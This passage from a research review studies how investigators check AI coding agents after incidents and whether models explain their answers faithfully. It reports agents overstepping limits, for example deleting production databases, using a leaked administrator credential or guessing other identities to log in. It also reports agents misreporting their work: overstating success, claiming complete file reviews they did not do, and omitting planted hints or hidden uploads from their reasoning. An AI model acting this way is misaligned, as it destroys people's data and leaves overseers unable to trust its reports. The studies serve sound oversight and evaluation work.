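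His other example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which the social network X suspended for less than half an hour that month. In *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, Al-Sibai counted three main explanations from Grok, some of which conflicted. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said Grok did not know why it had happened, according to PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool*. Grok had less evidence to work from than the PocketOS agent, which could at least read its own commands.

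Goedecke adds a practical objection. He thinks a model whose conversation contains an admitted blunder is more likely to blunder again, so he recommends returning to the point just before the mistake and rewording the request. He offers no measurements for this, but the advice is easy to follow.

These arguments are more a reason to doubt the agent's answer than to ignore it, because an unreliable account can still contain facts that investigators can check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about what is evidently Crane's report. The account is self-reported, but anyone can test directly whether one credential gave access to both the live database and the backups.

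One such lead is the agent's own reply, in which it said it had not read Railway's documentation. A log of the session would show whether it had opened any. The documentation for the command includes the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data," which a Railway employee quotes in *Postgress volume lost*, a help forum thread about a deletion eleven days before this one. Reading that warning might not have stopped the agent, because it doesn't cover whether staging and production share a volume, which is what the agent claimed to have guessed wrong.

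### Records and permissions

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* lists linked records that would raise the grade it gives the PocketOS evidence, including the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls, the credentials it used, the state of the backups and a timeline. An investigator could use these records to establish whether the search or the decision came first, without asking the agent.

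A more detailed record can prove more. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* proposes logging each tool call with the user's authorisation. In the Replit case, such a log would have shown the violation if Replit had marked the database tool as destructive. If an agent acts through a general command line, the log would show an unapproved command but not what the command deleted. The PocketOS agent used a general web command, so the same limit would probably apply.

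Permissions explain why the damage was possible, whatever the model computed, and people can inspect them before anything goes wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approval for each command while their machines held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the organisation did not treat the deletions as security incidents, although another task could have ended differently.

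An agent with limited rights may still go beyond them. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), researchers gave agents restricted accounts and left an administrator's credential in a table. The credential appeared on the agent's screen in 106 of the 4,032 main trials, and the agent used it in 24. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24, so the rate is weak evidence about a model like Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate task, no agent came across the credential, but in 127 of 288 trials the blocked agent guessed another identity and tried to log in under it.

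### Rerunning the incident with one thing changed

Logs and permissions don't show which part of the situation led the agent to act. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes restoring the state from a step partway through the run, changing only the suspected item in what the agent reads, and letting the agent continue.

Even restoring a saved state can go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states at a low failure rate and 20 at a higher one, because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The test used a scripted program to make the choices, so it does not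 show how much such an error would change a language model's behaviour.

The model's behaviour also varies by chance, so it may avoid a mistake on the second attempt even if nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares reruns in which the experimenter replaces a single action with reruns that keep the original action. The agent continues from that point in both sets. Only the difference in success between the two sets counts as evidence that the original action helped cause the failure.

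It also matters which step is rerun. Shah (2026) argues in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out the harm is usually not the one where the agent decided on it. At PocketOS, rerunning only the delete command could miss the agent's earlier decision to search for an access token. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated his method on only two artificial models of cause and effect.

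*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of reruns, in which 96 reported incidents were rebuilt offline. Nearly all the rebuilds have both an incident version and a control version that lacks only the supposed cause. For Replit, both versions contain a code freeze and a request to repair a search function. In the incident version, the project's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The commercial coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code asked for permission and caused no harm in three sessions each.

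Wang and colleagues disregarded the agents' own accounts of why they acted, because the agents' final messages often omitted or denied the harm. To find the causes, they changed one element at a time in the rebuilds where each model had failed most. Without changes, these rebuilds led to harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, depending on the model.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Repeat the rule in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
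| Add a neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Add a note of equal length that names the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the other four models |

In these rebuilds, telling the agent what its next step would destroy helped much more than repeating the rule. A confession that just lists broken rules suggests a different remedy, which is to state the rules more forcefully.

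The team also returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and tested changes there, having the same model choose again five times for each change. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by at least half and a neutral note did not. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the step and that the agent had never seen the hazard. In 42 sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step even with a warning directly before it.

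The PocketOS agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging can be tested this way. An investigator could rebuild the session and, just before the delete command, add a line telling the model that the volume holds production data. If the model then stops in most reruns, but still deletes the volume after a neutral line, the missing information was a cause, which supports the agent's account. If it deletes the volume despite being told about the production data, the account is wrong or incomplete. Two further rebuilds could test other changes, one removing the access token from the file and the other extending the git rule to all destructive commands.

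Such a test needs a record of the session up to that point. In 12 of their 108 rebuilds, Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the harmful step with any model, mostly because the public reports left out the conversation and tool outputs that had led to it. Without those records, researchers have to guess what happened, and their result may not apply to the original agent.

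## Coding agents' work reports checked against their records

Crane questioned the coding agent after the PocketOS deletion, but developers rarely do this. They often rely on the report the agent writes when it finishes a task. For the braking routine, such a report might state that the routine is complete, that all tests pass and that the car now stops in time. Anyone with the session log can check each of these claims without asking the agent.

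Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked agents' reports from real development work against logs of that work. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't fully support it. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently, comparing an explanation with the process that produced the model's output.

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built from public code repositories whose developers had agreed to have their sessions logged. The logs contain the developer's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In the latest release, only about 6,600 of almost 18,000 sessions also include the model's reasoning. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

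### Claims that users challenged and agents conceded

Yang and colleagues drew two separate samples. For the first, they started with 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reports from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. An admission alone proves little, so the researchers also compared each claim with the session's records. The records were too thin to classify 56 of the 395 claims. The other 339, from 258 cases, fall into four categories:

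| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but had sent its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks, but the directory listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a program prints no closing message in trial mode, but the user had a trial run with that message |
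| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. Two authors coded the claims independently and agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

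Most of these reports described work that the agent had done. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. Far more often, the agent had made an edit or passed a test but claimed more than the edit or test established. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next try. Similarly, a braking routine tested only against a simulated radar could pass and still fail with a real one, and a reviewer who only confirmed that the test had run would not notice the problem.

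Invented work is more prominent in the descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classified mismatches between these descriptions and the code. In 45.4% of the mismatches, the description claimed a change that the code did not contain. The figure was 74.0% for GitHub Copilot, while the main problem for Cursor and Devin was leaving out significant changes. The mix of errors evidently depends on the agent and the kind of report. It also depends on what people notice, because the sample of conceded claims contains only errors that a user spotted and objected to.

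### A database fix that created no tables

In one session, a developer reported that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

The agent re-examined the routine only after the developer objected. The routine split a file of SQL database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so it discarded all the commands and created nothing.

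A log of the agent's edits would have shown that it had added the calls, but someone had to read the routine or run the program to refute the claim about the tables. Yang and colleagues classify this error as treating an intermediate result as proof that a function works. This category accounts for 56 of the 339 claims, compared with 110 for incomplete work reported as complete and 71 for behaviour that fails under a promised condition.

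In the 286 cases whose follow-up the researchers could trace, resolving errors like these took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The means were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### A cause for silence that nobody isolated

Another agent was trying to find out why an application played no sound. The playback code normalised the audio, adjusted its volume, and passed it to a component that turned it into a stream for the player. The agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that this component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated this possibility as fact, saying that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data".

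No observation in the session singled out that component. The agent wrote a replacement that compiled, but this showed only that the code was valid. Later, sound played when the code bypassed the whole processing chain, so the fault could have been anywhere in the chain. To isolate the cause, someone would have had to replace only the last component.

The records contradict the claim about the database tables. They don't support the claim about the audio component, but it could still be true. Yang and colleagues count both as unfaithful. Of the 42 faulty technical explanations, 25 gave a cause that the evidence did not establish, and 17 stated a wrong rule about how a tool or code behaves. An engineer who accepts an unproven cause may repair the wrong part and leave the real fault in the software.

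### How often reports contain such claims

The conceded claims can't show how common unfaithful claims are, because the researchers selected them for being wrong. To estimate that, they drew a second sample, taking one report from each of 500 random sessions where possible. After they removed reports that were out of scope or couldn't be classified, 435 remained. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The category shares from the first sample may not apply to these reports.

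One author annotated the reports and another verified the results, which is a weaker safeguard than two independent readings. A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported its full scope, but the absence of a test was not enough to make it unfaithful. Claims that the records could not settle stayed unresolved and did not add to the 37.24%, so the true share for these reports may be higher. The sessions come from early adopters working on public code, and a developer who abandoned a session may have left no log of it. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the figure as a result for their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat, and it is even less informative about companies that develop brakes.

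False reports can be even more common under controlled conditions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the output of the agent's tool calls. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

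The researchers had designed these tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) found far fewer false reports when agents did short tasks in small repositories. He looked for agents that claimed passing tests without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did at least one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the 14 set-ups never did. A long safety review is more like the file-review tasks than Parikh's, so a team that delegates one has good reason to check which files the agent opened.

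### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also automated their check. FaithDetector uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a complete report and the log of the work before it. It does not receive anything the user or agent wrote later, since a complaint could reveal which claim was wrong. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the records, guided by the four categories. For a claim of success, it checks which parts of the task and which operating conditions the work covered. For a test result, it checks whether the test concerned the version named in the report. FaithDetector then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its reasons, with excerpts from the log as evidence.

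It matters which version an agent tested, because it may deliver a different one. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs, but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from the second sample. The counts in this table follow from the published rates:

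| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 421 of 484 (86.98%) | 289 of 484 (59.71%) |
| False alarms among 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on the first and 97.21% on the second. Its recall on unfaithful claims, 86.98%, is more informative for a safety engineer, because it means the detector missed 63 of them, about one in eight.

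About 21% of the claims in this test were unfaithful. If only 5% were, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 43 of every 1,000 claims and wrongly flag about 21, so about a third of its alarms would be false. The scores cover only claims that the annotators listed, and the researchers acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share errors. The comparison does not show that the four categories produced the improvement, because the baseline also lacked FaithDetector's instruction to judge every claim in a fixed format.

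One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, which the baseline missed. Another agent reported that an installation command had generated a file. The log showed that the file had not existed before and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file was there. An engineer might prefer FaithDetector's stricter standard for a test report on a braking system.

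Asking a language model for an overall verdict on a session has worked less well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges on customer-service tasks in which agents sometimes claimed success although the database had not changed as required. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges gave higher completion scores to sessions with confident closing language, regardless of the actual outcome. Some of the judges were much older than GPT-6 Astra, so part of the difference in results may come from the models rather than from checking claims individually.

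*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that links the claims in a session to the actions, files and checks that support them. People who want to check the claims themselves can use a tool like this.

### Faulty claims before a wrong patch

Errors in a report may start in what the model writes about the code before it edits anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked this reasoning in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (October 2026). They ran four models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real repositories, and kept the chain of thought from all 400 runs. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because commercial services usually hide the original reasoning.

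A language model first extracted every claim that someone could check against the task description, the original code or a library's documentation. It left out plans, open questions and statements about the agent's own edits. It extracted 76,537 claims, about 191 per run, which made up only 18.5% of the reasoning text.

An assessment agent then judged each claim as supported, refuted or unresolved. It worked in a fresh copy of the original code, where it could run tests and consult documentation, and it had to cite evidence whenever it judged a claim supported or refuted. The researchers withheld the finished patch and its test results so that the outcome could not influence the verdicts. The agent refuted 11.2% of the claims. When people checked 896 of the refuted claims, they agreed with the agent on 86.3%, which lowers the estimate to 9.6%. Nobody searched systematically for errors that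 the agent had missed, so 9.6% is a lower bound.

The models described the requirements more accurately than the code. About 5.5% of their claims about what the task required were faulty, compared with 13.5% of claims about the existing code and 14.7% of claims about whether a proposed fix would work. Most faulty claims named real functions and files but misdescribed them. In one run, the model added a check for invalid settings and said that the program would call it on loading. The program checked only the top level of its settings, so it never called the new check and accepted the invalid values.

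Faulty claims were almost as common when the agent succeeded. Of the 212 runs that solved their task, 205 contained at least one. Often the agent noticed the error later, or the patch did not depend on it. To find out which claims mattered, the researchers repaired each of the 188 wrong patches by hand and searched the reasoning for errors related to the defects. They found such errors in 127 runs. These errors were only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in failed runs, so a reviewer given a full list of errors would still have to work out which ones had affected the patch.

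The researchers then replayed each failed run up to the moment before submission, corrected one of these claims in a message and asked the agent to revise its patch. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%). Only 21 replays solved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour. For example, one agent had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users and guessed that tags were case-sensitive. The forum converts all tags to lower case, so anyone could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED", which the tests did not check.

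Wang and colleagues conclude that the faulty claims caused the defects, but the replays are not strong enough evidence to establish this. The correction arrived after the patch already contained the defect, and it told the agent what to look for, so it could have helped the agent fix a defect that the claim had not caused. A stronger test would correct the claim where it first appears and compare the result with that of a neutral message, like the notes in the rebuilt deletion incidents. The researchers chose the later point because an earlier change could have produced a patch too different to compare.

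In the other 61 failed runs, they found no faulty claim directly linked to a defect. One agent correctly listed a function it had to move to another file, then deleted it from the old file but never added it to the new one. Checking the reasoning for errors would not have revealed the omission.

### What the log cannot settle

The assessment agent could refute a statement about how a program loads its settings because it could inspect the program. Neither it nor FaithDetector could inspect the model's reasons in the same way. Wang and colleagues did not study why the models made faulty claims. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a language model labelled the causes of each problem, and about 48% of its labels for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine".

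Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, assessed whether a session log can provide each of eleven things that reviewers want to know. They judged that the log directly provides only the origin of a change, meaning the agent, model and prompt that produced it. It provides partial information about the rationale, because it may contain the reasoning that the agent wrote before an edit. They recommend labelling that reasoning as the agent's explanation, not as observed fact.

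Even a plainly false report does not show what the model had concluded. In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" although the log records a failure. If the model acknowledges the failure in its reasoning just before the report, they treat the report as dishonest, on the assumption that the reasoning reflects the model's judgment. Without that reasoning, they leave the question of honesty open, because the agent may have misread the result. They do not accept a later explanation as direct evidence of the model's judgment. The assumption about reasoning can also fail. They cite a case in which a model described answering without any tools in its reasoning, while it attempted to upload data to an outside server.

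For the braking routine, a record can sometimes rule out the agent's stated reason. If the agent reports that it took the value 15 from the specification, but the complete log shows that no specification entered its context, the explanation is false. If the agent did read a specification containing 15, the explanation could be true, but the log alone cannot confirm it.

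## Testing a language model's explanation of its own answer

When experimenters cannot confirm a model's stated reason from a log, they can introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model reports it. For example, if adding a comment changes the number in the model's answer from 25 to 15, a faithful explanation should mention the comment.

### The planted-hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompts for a set of reasoning tasks, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Later versions mostly use multiple-choice questions and work like this:

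1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The experimenter picks a different answer, adds a hint that points to it, and asks the question again.
3. The experimenter keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. In the others, the hint had no visible effect, so the model had nothing to disclose.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning in these cases and decides whether it credits the hint.

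The score is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning credits the hint. If a hint switches 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning credits it in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Earlier that year, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models, so 25% was not low for the time.

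Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and always pointed the hint at a wrong answer. The sixth kind, which moves the hinted answer to position A, adds no text that a judge could look for. The other five switched 10,276 answers:

| Hint | What the model reads | Switched answers | Reasoning credits the hint |
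|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Someone got this answer from a database without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

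Across all five, the reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two hints that appeal to social pressure had the lowest rates. In software work, a remark that the lead engineer prefers 15 resembles these two hints more than it resembles a stolen answer key.

The score also depends heavily on how the experimenter runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues measured. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. He also scored the same answers with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3%, compared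 with 53.9% from the main judge. The second method counted any mention of the professor, even if the model then argued for the answer on other grounds, while the main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

Most users see only the final answer, where acknowledgments are much rarer. By a rough keyword count, references to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and omit most of the reasoning, whatever its content. Either way, an engineer who reads only the agent's closing message would miss any acknowledgment that appears only in the chain of thought.

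### Chance switches and models that ignore hints

A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026), which uses the test to evaluate a training method, reduces this risk by asking open-ended questions, where a chance match is less likely than in a question with four options. It also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) samples each question 200 or 500 times with and without each hint, and compares answer frequencies instead of relying on a single switch.

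The most capable models have become harder to test because they follow planted hints less often. If a model almost never switches its answer, step 3 leaves too few cases to score. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still affect some models, however. In Young's experiment, they changed 20.2% to 44.6% of answers, depending on the model.

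Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rates of up to 13% in models then in commercial use, and far lower rates in reasoning models.

### Asking the model after it has answered

Crane questioned his agent only after the deletion, while the hint test examines reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested questioning a model after it has answered. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always include Einstein. Then they planted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence. One version was an instruction to avoid Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans.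 In a milder version, the reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

The expected items appeared in more than 99% of the normal lists but in only 7% to 44% of the lists after planting, so the reasoning clearly shaped the answers. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and counted how often the model gave the planted reason as its own:

| Model | Hostile reason disclosed | Mild reason disclosed |
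|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise, the models typically gave other respectable reasons, such as Einstein overshadowing scientists who also deserve a mention. The difference between the columns matters for incident investigations because a model that readily reports an acceptable reason may still leave out an embarrassing one.

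Some of these rates are too low because the researchers asked the question in every run with a planted reason, including runs where the model listed the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 listed it in 43.6% of runs with the mild reason. If all its disclosures came from the remaining runs, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of them. The same correction raises its rate for the hostile reason to only about 7%, so the main finding still holds. Hao and colleagues also found that activation directions associated with deception were strongly active while the models invented reasons. This correlation does not establish that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

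### What silence about a hint proves

If a model changes its answer after receiving a hint, and the change was not due to chance, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint has left out something that affected the answer. The steps it does mention may still have influenced the answer too. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. Any verbal explanation must compress a computation spread over a whole network, so it will leave out some of the influences.

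In the hint test on three small models, the reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched cases. Replacing the whole chain of thought in these cases with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Where the answer changed, the model had relied on its written reasoning even though that reasoning did not mention the hint.

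A hint can also influence a model's answer through its reasoning without being mentioned there. Suppose a comment recommending 15 metres leads a model to reason, without mentioning the comment, that a short distance avoids needless braking in dense traffic, and that reasoning leads it to write 15. Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an influence that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it.

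Their other argument is weaker. They reason that if a model merely leaves the hint out of an explanation, some of its repeated explanations should mention it. With the professor hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. But if each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A high figure is therefore compatible with explanations that usually omit the hint, and an engineer normally reads only one. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more attempts hardly raised the figure.

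The distinction also matters less for fixing code than for judging the model, because an engineer needs to know about the outdated comment either way.

A perfect score on the hint test would not show that a model explains its own answers faithfully either. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper, a program placed around an existing model, can raise the score to 100% without changing the model, if the model's answers are deterministic and a second model correctly recognises whether an explanation credits the hint.

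An average across many explanations also does not show which ones to distrust. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled individual chains of thought from four models. They judged 23% of the chains with correct answers unfaithful (185 of 790) and 52% of those with wrong answers (204 of 393), so a correct answer is only weak evidence of faithful reasoning. The experts could not observe the models' computation, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and could have missed an invented explanation that had no gaps.

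### Predicting the model's answers to related questions

Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, from February 2026, does not require misleading hints. It is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

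The researchers turned records from seven datasets on health, business and ethics into yes-or-no questions. They paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models served as observers. Each saw a model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the related one, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is the rise in accuracy. Because an observer who is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points, the researchers also calculated a normalised gain:

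normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the absolute gain is 6 percentage points and the normalised gain is 30%, because the explanation removed 6 of the 20 points of error. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The result held when the observers read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

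The same explanation can pass this test and fail the hint test. Suppose a model has to decide whether a car at 50 kilometres per hour can safely start braking 15 metres from an obstacle. It answers no at first, perhaps because the margin is small. With the comment "the lead engineer considers 15 metres enough", it answers yes and explains that the car needs only about 12 metres to stop. The explanation leaves out the comment, so it fails the hint test. An observer then predicts the model's answers for other speeds, with the comment still in the prompt:

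| Speed | Stopping distance | Model's answer | Prediction from the first answer alone | Prediction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 8 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 km/h | 17 m | No | Yes | No |
| 70 km/h | 24 m | No | Yes | No |

The explanation raises the observer's accuracy from one prediction in three to all three, a normalised gain of 100%. If the model had said it relied on the lead engineer, it would have passed the hint test, but the observer would have predicted yes every time and been no more accurate than without the explanation.

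The prediction test could detect that the explanation left out the comment, but only if some of the related questions didn't include that comment. Mayne and colleagues take their questions from real records, so the questions cover realistic differences between patients or employees but not influences that never vary in the data. An engineer adapting the test to generated code would have to include prompts with and without old comments, specifications and earlier limits.

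Explanations also sometimes made observers' predictions worse. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle. Explanations misled all five observers in about 6% to 9% of cases for the commercial models in the researchers' detailed comparison, and in 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Some of these cases occur because models answer the same question inconsistently, which no explanation could help observers predict. Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average, so it may not give enough assurance for safety-critical uses, where the worst cases matter.

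### Self-knowledge and introspection

An explanation could help an observer simply because it describes sensible criteria that any capable model would use. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. In the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%.

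The researchers attribute the difference to knowledge that a model has about itself and other models lack. Some models might have drawn on their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning. Substitute explanations from models that knew only the question and the answer still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth could arise without a model examining its own computation, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, and the same criteria may influence both.

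Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in experiments published in October 2025. He added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The text contained no trace of the concept, so the model could not infer it from there, whereas the PocketOS agent could infer its failings from the visible commands. Claude models sometimes noticed and named the concept, but usually did not. A report about an internal state can therefore depend on that state, though not reliably. To explain why a routine contains 15, the model would also have to identify which of many activations mattered, which is harder than noticing one that an experimenter has amplified.

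### Whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on model size, covering 75 models from 13 families. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the words that changed their answers. In one case, a model had to decide whether a text implied that an older man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. After the researchers described a building in the text as "greyish", it switched to "entailment" with a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the inserted word.

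A test that counts only the influential words an explanation omits is easy to cheat, because an explanation that repeats the entire question omits none. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted how often explanations mentioned words that had made no difference. They treated the explanations as detectors of influential words, and asked for several lengths to get different detection thresholds. From these they calculated an AUROC, on which repeating the question scores only 0.5.

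Within each family, larger models scored higher, and faithfulness rose with accuracy. The researchers point out that these were common-sense tasks, on which an accurate model's plausible reason and real reason probably don't conflict. They leave open whether the trend holds when a model has an incentive to hide its reason.

Later results are less encouraging. In the prediction test, the scores of six Qwen 3 models rose steadily with size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. His models came from different families and were trained differently, so he could not isolate the effect of size. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability, which fits all three sets of results. A team therefore has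 no reason to assume that the largest available model will explain its code most faithfully.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

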